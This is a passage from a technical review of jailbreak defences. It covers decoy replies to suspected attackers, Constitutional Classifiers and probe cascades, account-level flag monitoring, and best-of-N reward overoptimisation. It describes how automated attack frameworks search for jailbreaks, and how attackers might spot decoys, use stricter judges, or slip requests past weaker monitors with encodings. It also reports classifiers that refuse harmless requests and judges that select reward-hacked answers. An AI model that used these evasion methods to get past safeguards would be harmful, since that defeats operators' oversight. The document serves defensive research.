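- t is the share of decoys that trick the attacker's judge.
- K is the verification budget, the number of accepted replies that the attacker can check properly.

The model assumes the worst case for the defender, in which every prompt would produce a harmful reply if nothing stopped it. It also assumes that the two judges err independently and that the attacker's judge always recognises a refusal.

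Under blocking, a try succeeds if the defender's judge misses the harmful reply and the attacker's judge recognises it. The probability of this is

p = d(1 − a).

If d is 5% and a is 10%, then p is 0.05 × 0.9 = 4.5%. The chance of at least one success in 100 tries is 1 − 0.955^100, or about 99%. Reducing the defender's miss rate to 1% would only delay the attacker, who would then need about 510 tries to reach 99%.

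As long as p is above zero, the chance of success approaches 1 as the number of tries grows. The tries don't have to be independent, provided the chance of finding an acceptable reply on the next try never falls below some fixed minimum above zero. The attacker needs to check only one accepted reply, because in this worst case the only harmless replies are refusals, and the judge rejects them all.

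### How decoys limit success

With decoys, the attacker's judge still accepts a real success on 4.5% of tries. But the defender now sends a decoy on the 95% of tries where it detects the attack. If decoys trick the attacker's judge half the time, it accepts a decoy on 47.5% of tries. The positive predictive value of the attacker's judge is therefore

d(1 − a) / (d(1 − a) + t(1 − d)) = 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.475) = 8.7%.

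Making more tries doesn't help, because real successes and accepted decoys increase in the same proportion. An attacker who can check K accepted replies finds a real one with a probability of at most

1 − (1 − positive predictive value)^K.

This is about 9% if the attacker can check one reply and about 60% if the attacker can check ten.

With 26 checks, the attacker's chance of finding at least one real success passes 90%, so decoys mainly make each success take more work. In this example, the attacker has to check about 12 accepted replies per real success, which is a serious obstacle only if each check is slow.

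The limit also applies to a single round of search. An attacker who runs several rounds and checks K replies in each gets more checks overall. Soosahabi and Namsani don't model this, but they expect decoys to do more damage over several rounds because an accepted decoy can misdirect later rounds.

Good detection is still essential, since the defender can send a decoy only after detecting an attack. If the defender's miss rate were 20% instead of 5%, the limit for one check would rise from 9% to 31%.

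The worst-case assumption also exaggerates the advantage of decoys over blocking. Suppose only one prompt in ten would produce a harmful reply, the attacker's judge accepts 5% of ordinary harmless replies, and the defender never flags a harmless reply. Then only about 9% of the replies the attacker accepts under blocking are real successes. Decoys would lower this to about 5%, a much smaller improvement than the model's main result suggests.

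### Testing decoys against three attacks

To make each decoy, Soosahabi and Namsani have a small model write a cooperative opening, then shuffle the words of the request, expand them into about 200 words of coherent but useless text, and add a follow-up question. They also tried asking a model without safeguards to write misleading answers directly, but it sometimes wrote genuinely harmful ones.

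They tested the decoys on six judges, using 500 requests from AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. The HarmBench judge accepted 43% of the decoys, the lowest rate of the six, and Meta's moderation model Llama Guard 3 accepted 98%. The 50% in the worked example therefore doesn't especially favour the defender.

The researchers then ran three complete attack frameworks on 50 of the requests: PAIR; GPTFuzz, which varies a stock of jailbreak templates; and AutoDAN-Turbo, which discovers and reuses jailbreak strategies. The targets were Vicuna, an older open model, and a version of Llama 3 modified not to refuse. Llama Guard 3 checked both models' replies, and the system replaced any it flagged as harmful with a refusal in one set of runs and a decoy in the other. Two language models checked the non-decoy replies that the attacks reported as successes, and the researchers settled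 any disagreements.

| Attack | Target | Real successes under blocking, out of 50 | Real successes with decoys, out of 50 | Runs that ended with an accepted decoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTFuzz | Vicuna | 10 | 0 | 44 |
| GPTFuzz | Modified Llama 3 | 10 | 1 | 42 |
| PAIR | Vicuna | 5 | 0 | 43 |
| PAIR | Modified Llama 3 | 5 | 0 | 47 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | Vicuna | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | Modified Llama 3 | 8 | 0 | 26 |

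Real successes fell from 41 in 300 runs to one. GPTFuzz accepted decoys and so stopped after six or seven iterations on average, compared with more than 30 under blocking. AutoDAN-Turbo rarely accepted decoys on Vicuna. The researchers suggest that the decoys instead distorted the scores it uses to choose strategies, but its drop from three successes to none is too small to show this.

The same filter triggered the refusals and the decoys, so better detection can't explain the difference. *Optional Traps* (2026) notes that few studies of deception against AI attackers include a control with the same protections but no decoys.

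But each attack ended at the first reply that satisfied its judge, even when that reply was a decoy. An attacker who recognised the decoy and kept searching would probably do better.

Blocking also worked much better than the simulation predicted. For PAIR's judge and Llama Guard, the simulation put the upper limit on the attack's success rate at nearly 100% after 100 tries with blocking. In the real attacks, PAIR succeeded on only 10% of requests within 50 tries, even against the model that didn't refuse. The simulation treats each try as independent, but a real filter probably keeps catching similar replies to the same request.

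### ProAct

Zhao and colleagues developed a similar defence called ProAct. When the target refuses a request, a second model receives a short summary of the topic and writes a decoy. A third model, the evaluator, judges whether the decoy looks like a successful jailbreak. If it doesn't, the second model receives the evaluator's reasons and tries again. Many of the decoys are meaningless strings of emoji, Morse code or other symbols, accompanied by a claim that they contain the full instructions.

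The researchers tested ProAct on all 96 combinations of six target models, four attacks and four collections of harmful requests. The attacks were PAIR, TAP and DAGR, which search for a single successful prompt, and X-Teaming, which attacks over a whole conversation. The averages below weight each combination of target and collection equally.

| Attack | Average success rate without ProAct | With ProAct |
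|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 34% | 1% |
| TAP | 42% | 4% |
| DAGR | 78% | 21% |
| X-Teaming | 85% | 42% |

The paper's headline figure, a reduction of "up to 94%", comes from a case where TAP's success rate fell from 94% to zero. The paper also reports that ProAct brought the success rate below 5% in 48 of the 96 combinations, but the rate was already below 5% in 18 of those 48.

ProAct did worst against X-Teaming, the strongest attack. This may be because it acts only after a refusal, and a strong attack can often get an answer without triggering one. With an added output filter that could also trigger decoys, X-Teaming succeeded against GPT-4.1 mini between 0% and 2% of the time, compared with 8% to 26% with the filter alone. DAGR still succeeded between 30% and 41% of the time.

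A larger test on 3,817 harmful requests gives the clearest comparison with ordinary blocking. X-Teaming succeeded on 89% of the requests when the target, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS, had no extra defence. A filter that detected malicious intent only reduced this to 87%, but adding ProAct lowered it to 30%.

These success rates all come from the attack frameworks' own reports, which makes them harder to interpret than the Keysight results. If a framework counted every reply its judge accepted, a convincing decoy would count as a success and raise the reported rate. The rates fell, so the reports must have excluded at least some decoys, but the paper doesn't explain how. ProAct would look less effective than it is if some decoys were still counted as successes, and more effective if the frameworks missed real successes.

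### Attackers who expect decoys

*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) notes that jailbreak defences that stopped a fixed set of attacks have failed once attackers could adapt. KataGo's patches failed in the same way. An attacker who expects decoys can use a stricter judge or combine several judges. Soosahabi and Namsani calculated what would happen if an attacker accepted a reply only when enough of their six judges gave it a high score. The table assumes that the defender misses 5% of harmful replies.

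| Judges that must agree | Score required from each | Decoys accepted | Real successes missed | Limit on success with one check | With five checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 6 | 0.7 | 71% | 3% | 7% | 29% |
| 4 of 6 | 0.8 | 16% | 12% | 22% | 72% |
| 4 of 6 | 0.9 | 8% | 18% | 35% | 88% |

Soosahabi and Namsani emphasise that stricter rules make the attacker miss more real successes, but this loss seems small compared with the gain. Moving from the loosest rule in the table to the strictest means the attacker needs about 18% more tries to find each real success, while the limit on success with one check rises fivefold. An attacker who can make many tries but few checks should accept that trade. However, the attacker needs six judgements of every reply, and the judges might miss more real successes than the table suggests, because the researchers measured this on plainly harmful answers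 that were easy to recognise.

Warning a single judge about the decoys helped much less. In another test on Vicuna, the researchers instructed PAIR's judge to give low scores to cooperative answers with no usable content. When the judge first scored a reply as a success, PAIR sent the same prompt three times and stopped only if at least two of the replies passed. Of the 37 replies it accepted, 35 were decoys. PAIR with the warned judge therefore had real successes on only two of the 50 requests, while ordinary PAIR had none against decoys. With the warned judge, PAIR succeeded on five requests when the defense used blocking instead.

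More specific advice might help more. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites an AI hacking agent that correctly identified honeypots (fake computer systems set up to attract intruders) in 97% of cases when its prompt listed clues to look for, and in 19% without the clues. But these honeypots were open source, so anyone can study their telltale features. A defender could vary its decoys to make them harder to learn.

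An attacker could probably also collect examples of decoys easily. The defender will detect almost any openly harmful request, so nearly every cooperative reply to one will be a decoy. The attacker could train a classifier on a few hundred of these replies. Neither study tested this, so their results give little evidence of how long a decoy system would keep working after attackers began to study it.

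### Harmless users and honesty

A false alarm does more harm when the system responds with a decoy instead of a refusal. A pharmacist who asks about overdoses and gets a refusal knows to look elsewhere, but one who gets a decoy may waste time on it or believe it.

Most decoys might go to harmless users like the pharmacist. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is an attack, and the defender's judge catches 95% of attacks but wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations. In a million conversations, it would flag 950 attacks and 9,990 harmless conversations, so more than 90% of decoys would go to harmless users.

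Zhao and colleagues report that ProAct doesn't reduce a model's usefulness, because the two models they tested scored the same on a standard instruction-following test with and without it. But that test consists of ordinary tasks that a model has little reason to refuse, so it doesn't show what happens to the harmless users who would receive decoys because the model refuses their requests by mistake. Soosahabi and Namsani didn't study harmless users either, and they accept that clear refusals may sometimes be necessary.

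A defender could wait for more evidence before sending decoys. *Active Honeypot Guardrail System* (2025) proposes offering harmless bait over several turns to users who seem suspicious and watching whether they pursue it. *HoneyTrap* (2026) also draws attackers into a longer exchange, using vague but highly detailed replies that make them think they are close to success. Waiting should reduce false alarms from a single odd message, but it would help less with a toxicologist or novelist whose harmless questions look suspicious every time.

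Decoys also conflict with rules that require models to be honest. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) says a model should refuse rather than lie when asked about its confidential instructions. It allows lying only as a last resort, to protect information explicitly marked as confidential or when a user is clearly acting in bad faith to extract the instructions. These exceptions concern secrets in the model's instructions, so they don't obviously cover fake answers to requests for dangerous help.

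OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) announced a version of the spec organised around five values. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) lists honesty and transparency as one of them and considers the new version similar to the old one in practice.

One reply is that a separate system could write the decoys, so that the main model never has to lie. Soosahabi and Namsani also favour this arrangement, but their reason is that training a general-purpose model to mislead some users could make it less reliable for others. A separate system might keep the main model honest, but the user would still receive a false answer from the same service and couldn't tell which system wrote it.

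An operator could announce that it sends decoys to suspected attackers. This might deter some attackers, but it would also give honest users a reason to distrust any strange answer. Decoys are easier to justify when the suspicious requests come from automated agents and no person is likely to rely on the answers. Soosahabi and Namsani also consider this the more suitable setting.

### When attackers can test what they receive

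Decoys work only if the attacker has trouble telling whether an answer is real. Soosahabi and Namsani exclude cases where the attacker can easily check every attempt directly, such as by trying out a stolen key. Some of ProAct's decoys are also easy to check, because an attacker can decode Morse code or a simple letter cipher with a few lines of code and find that the message is meaningless. More capable judges were already harder to fool this way. Decoys written in one such letter cipher fooled an evaluator based on the small GPT-4.1 nano 84% of the time, but fooled an evaluator based on GPT-5 only 59% of the time.

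A defender can still mislead an attacker who tests the results if the test runs on a system the defender controls. Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, protected web applications with decoys and isolated copies of the applications. Once a router had identified a client as an attacker, it sent all that client's later requests to the copy. In about half of the runs with decoys, an AI attacker called ARTEX carried out a working exploit on the copy while the real application remained intact. Because the exploit worked on the copy, testing it gave ARTEX no sign that anything was wrong.

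ARTEX also reported a planted fake secret as genuine on 30 of 120 tasks. In five of those reports, it correctly labelled another item as a decoy. It never compromised the real application in the runs with decoys. But the router can redirect attackers only after identifying them, so an attacker whose first few requests contain a working exploit could still reach the real system.

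## Classifiers that guard deployed models

Refusals and decoys both depend on detecting the attack first. Companies that offer language models to the public often do this with classifiers, smaller AI models that check a conversation as it happens and stop the answer if it looks dangerous. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published detailed tests of its version, Constitutional Classifiers.

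Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, set out to stop universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get detailed answers to nearly every forbidden question in a subject such as chemical weapons. They reason that a novice attempting a complex process needs many accurate answers and can't tell which ones are wrong, so a jailbreak that works only occasionally is of little use. The classifier can therefore miss some harmful answers, as long as no single method gets most of them through. Similarly, Anthropic's draft scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks gives a technique a lower score if only some of its output works and it takes an expert to tell which.

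### Training a judge from written rules

The "constitution" is a list of rules in plain language that describes harmful and harmless kinds of content. For example, it classes buying restricted chemicals as harmful and explaining high-school chemistry as harmless. A language model without safety training writes requests in each category and answers to them. The researchers translate and reword these examples, wrap them in known jailbreaks and generate new attacks. They then add ordinary harmless conversations and train language models to tell harmful content from harmless. When a new danger appears, they can edit the rules and generate new examples.

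The 2025 system had two classifiers. One checked the user's prompt. The other checked the answer after every token, predicted whether the complete answer would be harmful, and cut it off if the score passed a threshold.

In the first test, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could get a guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying, though the true figure could be from about 3,200 to 7,400. An answer counted if a language model grader gave it at least half the score of an answer from an unguarded model. None of the 113 submitted reports answered all ten questions.

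The more successful participants mostly fooled the grader instead of the classifiers. Some reworded a question until it was practically harmless, and others got the model to write very long answers that happened to mention enough of the expected details. Participants also learned which of their answers had passed, something a real attacker without expertise couldn't easily find out.

However, this prototype was unusable because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. A later version used smaller classifiers and a much longer list of harmless content. It raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. On automated tests, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to below 5%. The paper's abstract reports both the red-teaming hours and the 0.38-point increase, but the hours were spent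 on the prototype, and the increase was measured on the later version, which covered only chemical weapons. When the researchers applied the improved training to the wider set of weapons from the first test, the system refused about 1.74% of traffic.

### One check of the whole exchange

Checking prompts and answers separately left a gap. An attacker could hide a request in harmless-looking pieces, or have the model answer in code words that looked innocent to a classifier that couldn't see the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) closed much of this gap with an exchange classifier, which checks the prompt first and then keeps checking the answer alongside the prompt as the model writes it.

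They measured robustness by counting high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gave. Red-teamers found 13 of these in 695,000 tries against the older design and two in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. But the exchange classifier needed 50% more compute, because it ran a larger model over every answer.

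### Saving the costly check for suspicious cases

To reduce compute, the researchers used a cascade. A light classifier checks every exchange and sends the suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier that uses more compute. The light classifier doesn't refuse anything by itself, so its threshold can be low enough to send on many harmless exchanges. It has to be low because the second classifier never checks an attack that the first one misses.

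If the two checks cost c₁ and c₂ per exchange, and the first sends on a share e of exchanges, the average cost is

c₁ + e × c₂.

In the first version of the cascade, the light check used about a third as much compute as the heavy one and sent about 10% of traffic on to it. The cascade therefore used 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute needed to run the heavy check on everything. The light check accounted for 77% of that, so any large further saving had to come from reducing the light check's compute.

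Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a linear probe, the same kind of simple classifier that can detect false answers from a model's activations. The guarded model already computes its activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. They estimate that, for an open model with 27 billion parameters, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. With c₁ near zero and 5.5% of traffic sent on, the total falls to about 0.055. This is an eighth of the earlier figure and matches the saving they report.

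Training such a probe is awkward because each example has one label for the whole exchange, while the probe has to give a score at every token. A harmful exchange may begin with several harmless sentences, and ordinary training would penalise the probe for scoring them as harmless. The researchers therefore weight the error at each token t by

w_t = exp(z_t / τ) / Σ exp(z_s / τ),

where z_t is the probe's score averaged over the last 16 tokens, the sum runs over all positions s in the exchange, and τ sets how strongly the weight concentrates on the highest scores. A harmless opening gets little weight, but a confident false alarm gets a lot. The averaging stops a single odd token from ending an answer.

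For exchanges that the probe sends on, the system combines the two scores, giving the probe 55% of the weight. The probe uses the model's internal state and the second classifier uses the text, so they share fewer mistakes than two text classifiers do. Google has also tested cascades for its Gemini models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) uses two thresholds to determine which cases need a check beyond the probe, and the distance between them determines how much extra computation the system uses.

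The table compares the four systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested.

| System | Compute compared with the older design | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate checks | 100% | 13 in 695,000 tries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
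| Cascade with probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The paper's headline result is that the final system uses 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier. It uses about 29 times less than the older design. If the older design added about 24% to the compute needed to run the model, as in the 2025 paper, the final system would add less than 1%.

The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month of real traffic in which the classifiers recorded their verdicts without blocking anything. Cunningham and colleagues compare it with the 0.38% rate from 2025, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%, so the new techniques probably explain little of the drop. The final system also refused slightly more often than the two systems before it.

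Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found no universal jailbreak. The vulnerability counts are too small to rank the systems with confidence. If the final system and the older design were equally easy to break on each try, the final system would still do this well or better about 15% of the time. Experts outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the cascade without the probe, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

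### What false positives cost the defender

A defender can always catch more attacks by lowering the threshold for blocking, but the classifier then also blocks more harmless requests. The next table shows the effect of the refusal rates that Anthropic has measured or aimed for. It counts every refused request as harmless, which is nearly right if attacks are rare, and assumes that refusals are spread randomly across users.

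| Refusal rate | System | Harmless requests refused per million | Chance of at least one refusal in 1,000 harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44% | 2025 prototype | 440,000 | almost 100% |
| 1.74% | Improved version, wider set of weapons | 17,400 | almost 100% |
| 0.38% | Improved version, chemical weapons only | 3,800 | 98% |
| 0.1% | Target used to set thresholds in 2026 | 1,000 | 63% |
| 0.05% | 2026 cascade with probe | 500 | 39% |

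Suppose 100 in every million requests are attacks and the classifier catches 95 of them. At a refusal rate of 0.05%, it refuses about five harmless requests for each attack it blocks. At 0.38% it refuses 40, and at 44% more than 4,600. An attacker can discard their judge's false positives, but a defender's false positives block customers' harmless requests, so the false positive rate limits how strict a commercial classifier can be.

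In practice, refusals mostly affect people who work in the guarded subjects. Sharma and colleagues saw a larger rise in refusals on chemistry questions than on general traffic, and Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers on Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026, to block many requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic calls these requests a "safety margin". The system sent blocked requests to a less capable model instead of refusing them. Fewer than 5% of sessions involved such a switch, according to early company figures quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. But *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that in independent tests that ran into the safeguards, the model's accuracy on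 a standard set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93% to 56%.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, while a better classifier can reduce both. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that rewriting the biology rules to spell out harmless uses and retraining the classifier cut switches on biology requests by about 85%. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful requests, but the announcement gives no figure for how many it missed.

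A classifier trained to stop one attack can also flag more harmless requests. When Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked their technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more routine coding and debugging. OpenAI made a similar tradeoff. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says that the cybersecurity safeguards on its largest GPT-5.6 model block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than before, and that users whose harmless requests are flagged can retry with a less capable model.

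### Raising the price of search

In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, announced *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*. The paper describes an automated search that found universal jailbreaks for Constitutional Classifiers but triggered many flags. It concludes that defenders need to monitor batches of requests as well as single ones.

As a rough calculation, suppose a classifier flags 0.05% of a harmless user's requests and half of an attacker's. A harmless user who makes 1,000 requests has about a 1 in 5,800 chance of collecting five flags, while an attacker collects five after about ten tries. If the operator closed accounts after five flags, an attacker whose tries succeed 1 time in 10,000 would need about 1,000 accounts for a 63% chance of at least one success. Counting flags per account can therefore identify a persistent attacker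 with few mistakes, even when the classifier can't safely block more single requests.

This again assumes that false flags occur at random. In practice, the operator would have to check what the flagged requests had in common before closing the account. An attacker can also spread attempts over many accounts, which the operator can counter only by comparing requests across them. Bans do little against someone who gets a finished jailbreak from someone else and needs only a few attempts.

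Published red-teaming results leave out most of the protection that operators can get by watching for repeated blocks. Participants in Anthropic's programmes could continue after the classifiers blocked them, and it took 198,000 attempts to find the one high-risk vulnerability in the final system. An operator monitoring blocks would have had many chances to stop an ordinary customer before they found it.

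OpenAI uses automated systems to look for unsafe patterns across conversations. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), accounts the company considers higher-risk get monitors that take in more context and a model that refuses more cybersecurity requests. Such monitoring requires the operator to keep records. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days and customers can't opt out.

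Withholding feedback also forces an attacker to make more queries. In the attack on image classifiers described earlier, hiding the scores multiplied the number of queries by more than 200. But honest users want to know when and why a system has blocked them, and an attacker can use the same information to decide which attempts to abandon. Anthropic at first hid the safeguards that limited Fable 5's help with developing advanced language models. After AI researchers complained, it made them visible and told Fortune (2026), "We made the wrong tradeoff". It also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

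### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, measures safeguards by how long the institute's experts need to find a universal jailbreak. They found one in every system they tested. For requests about biological misuse, they needed 10 minutes on one leading model and over seven hours, about 40 times as long, on another released six months later.

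The experts spent the 10 minutes finding and applying a public attack and the seven hours developing a new one, so the ratio depends partly on whether a public one already existed. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, calls time a "pretty rough metric". The time needed also varies with the subject. On a single model, the team needed about five hours for biological requests and 10 minutes for other harmful ones, because the developer had concentrated its defences on biology. The Decoder reported that in 2026 the institute needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version.

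These times are much shorter than the 1,736 hours that Anthropic's red-teamers spent without finding a universal jailbreak, but that figure is the total for many people with different levels of skill. In Anthropic's 2025 test, 183 people spent a total of 4,720 hours, an average of about 26 hours each. The institute's testers attack models professionally and can reuse what they learned from earlier models.

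The institute also compared models' robustness with their general capability, using data from a public competition in which people attacked AI agents. Scores on graduate-level science questions explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). Davies describes a slight tendency for more capable models to resist attacks better, but attributes the large improvements to developers' investment in defences such as separate classifiers.

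On the capability-gap curve, by contrast, a more capable target is much harder to break. For an attacker that scores 0.75 on the academic test, raising the target's score from 0.75 to 0.85 lowers the predicted success rate from 31% to 13%. Both results can be right because the curve gives the average effect of capability, while R² measures how closely individual models follow a trend. Models with similar capability can differ greatly in their safety training. The attackers also differed, since the curve comes from AI attackers of widely varying ability that had up to 25 tries, while the competition's attacks came from people. If those people were much better at attacking than any model was at resisting, the models' capability would have had little effect on the results.

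Greater capability can make a guarded model easier to attack. The institute points out that an attacker and a strong model may be able to communicate in a language or encoding that a weaker monitoring model can't interpret. A probe may detect such attacks better than a separate classifier because it uses the strong model's own activations, which may reflect the meaning of the text even when it is encoded.

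## Choosing the best of many answers with a flawed reward model

Operators use classifiers to block answers, but they also use judges to choose between answers. In best-of-N selection, the operator draws N answers to a prompt, scores each with the judge and returns the highest-scoring one. The judge is often a reward model, which developers train on people's choices between pairs of answers. Here the defender runs the search, and it can go wrong without any attacker because it finds answers the judge overrates as well as good ones.

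### How selection favours the judge's errors

Suppose an answer's score is its true quality plus a random error, and the quality and error each follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. On average, half of a high score comes from quality and half from error. The table gives the averages for the top-scoring answer.

| Answers drawn (N) | Score of the chosen answer | Its true quality | Quality with a perfect judge |
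|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

The scores overstate the quality by a factor of two, but drawing more answers still helps.

Rare, large errors are more dangerous. Suppose 1 answer in 1,000 is bad in a way that earns the highest possible score. Best-of-10 returns such an answer about 1% of the time, best-of-100 about 10% and best-of-1,000 about 63%. The same formula gives an attacker's chance of success after N tries, but here "success" is a mistake by the operator's own judge.

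An attacker can discard a failed attempt, but an operator who automatically returns the top-scoring answer has no second check. False positives from a pass/fail judge, like the one Stroebl and colleagues studied, only limit how much extra sampling can help. When the judge gives scores instead, extra sampling can make the result worse, because a badly overrated answer can displace a good one.

### Measuring the rise and fall

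Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they replaced people with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They had it label pairs of answers and used 90,000 of these comparisons to train "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then selected answers with a proxy and scored those answers with the gold model.

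As N grew, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Overoptimisation means pushing the proxy score so far that true quality suffers. For best-of-N, the gold score followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where R is the improvement over a single answer, d measures how strongly the selection has acted, and α and β depend on the reward model. At first the α term dominates and quality rises. It peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back to the level of a single answer at d = α/β.

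The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the selected answers have moved from what the model would normally write. For each answer y, take the logarithm of how many times more likely selection makes it, then average over the selected answers:

KL = Σ π_N(y) log(π_N(y) / π(y)),

where π(y) is the answer's normal probability and π_N(y) its probability after selection. The KL divergence is zero when selection changes nothing. Best-of-N can make an answer at most N times as likely, so the KL divergence can't exceed log N. The usual expression is slightly lower:

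KL = log N − (N − 1)/N.

With natural logarithms, N = 100 gives 4.61 − 0.99 = 3.62, so d is 1.90. N = 1,000 gives 6.91 − 1.00 = 5.91, so d is 2.43. Drawing ten times as many answers increases d by only 28%, so quality declines gradually after its peak. If quality peaked at N = 100, it would not fall back to the level of a single answer until N reached about 5 million. Gao and colleagues chose the curve using data up to N = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000.

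Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the usual expression is only an upper limit on the KL divergence. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. Selection can at most double the better answer's probability, so the KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the usual expression gives 3.62 at N = 100 and keeps growing as N increases. The expression is nearly exact when the N answers are unlikely to include repeats, which is a safe assumption for long texts but not for yes/no questions or short numerical answers.

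Larger proxies and more training data both gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how much selection a given amount of data can support. In their model, the achievable gain in quality grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the operator allows. Once K passes log M, further selection brings no more real improvement and risks overoptimisation. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, this formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation. Since the KL divergence of best-of-N is about log N − 1, the largest useful N grows roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. But the gain itself grows very slowly. Going from a thousand comparisons to a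 million raises its limit by only about 41%.

None of this explains why quality falls. Gao and colleagues prove that the gold score would keep rising if all errors were like those in the first table. They suspect that the fall comes from answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length in answers that are already too long.

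### Competition between the highest scores

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, give a more precise explanation for problems whose answers are either right or wrong. Best-of-N succeeds only if the highest-scoring correct answer beats the highest-scoring incorrect one. Extreme-value theory, the mathematics of maximums and minimums, describes how these two top scores grow. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the highest of N scores is roughly

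μ + σ√(2 log N).

When N is small, the mean matters most. As N grows, the second term matters more, and the group with the wider spread wins even if its mean is lower.

Suppose correct answers have a mean score of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1, while incorrect answers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5.

| N | Top score among correct answers | Top score among incorrect answers |
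|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.65 | 3.22 |
| 90 | 4.50 | 4.50 |
| 10,000 | 5.79 | 6.44 |

The incorrect answers catch up at about N = 90. In general, using the subscripts c for correct and w for wrong, this happens at

N* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

This is only a rough guide, because it ignores how many of the N answers are correct. It is also very sensitive to the difference in spread. If the incorrect answers' standard deviation were 1.25 instead of 1.5, N* would be about 66 million, and no operator would see the decline.

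The means and spreads give four possible patterns. If correct answers have both the higher mean and the wider spread, accuracy keeps improving, and if incorrect answers have both, it keeps falling. If correct answers have the higher mean but incorrect ones have the wider spread, accuracy rises and then falls. If incorrect answers have the higher mean but correct ones have the wider spread, accuracy falls and then recovers.

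The researchers tested this on the answer sets from *Large Language Monkeys*, which contain 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. Six reward models scored the answers. In 71% of cases, correct answers had a higher mean score but incorrect answers had a wider spread of scores, so the theory predicts that accuracy eventually declines as N grows. Yet with one reward model, average accuracy over all problems was still rising at the largest N tested, from 33% at N = 32 to 39% at N = 8,192. On the problems where reward hacking occurred, average accuracy fell from 16% to 5%. These results are compatible if most of the predicted declines begin beyond N = 8,192.

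Simulated scores matched all four patterns and the predicted N*, but the researchers drew those scores from normal distributions, so the match mainly confirms the mathematics. For several reward models, a standard test rejected a normal distribution on more than half of the problems. The theory also covers other distributions, though the formula for N* applies only to normal ones.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, reach a similar conclusion by examining how often the reward model makes very large errors. If errors are normally distributed and equally large for good and bad answers, more sampling keeps helping. If very large errors are common enough, best-of-N eventually does no better than choosing at random. If errors are largest for the worst answers, it can eventually do worse than random.

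Their tests on real reward models found few failures. The top-scoring answers were correct less often than average in only six of 65 combinations of a reward model and a task, and all six involved programming. With one of these reward models, accuracy peaked at N = 2 and had fallen 5.9 percentage points by N = 32. With three others, choosing the top-scoring of 32 answers was 8 to 17 points less accurate than taking one at random.

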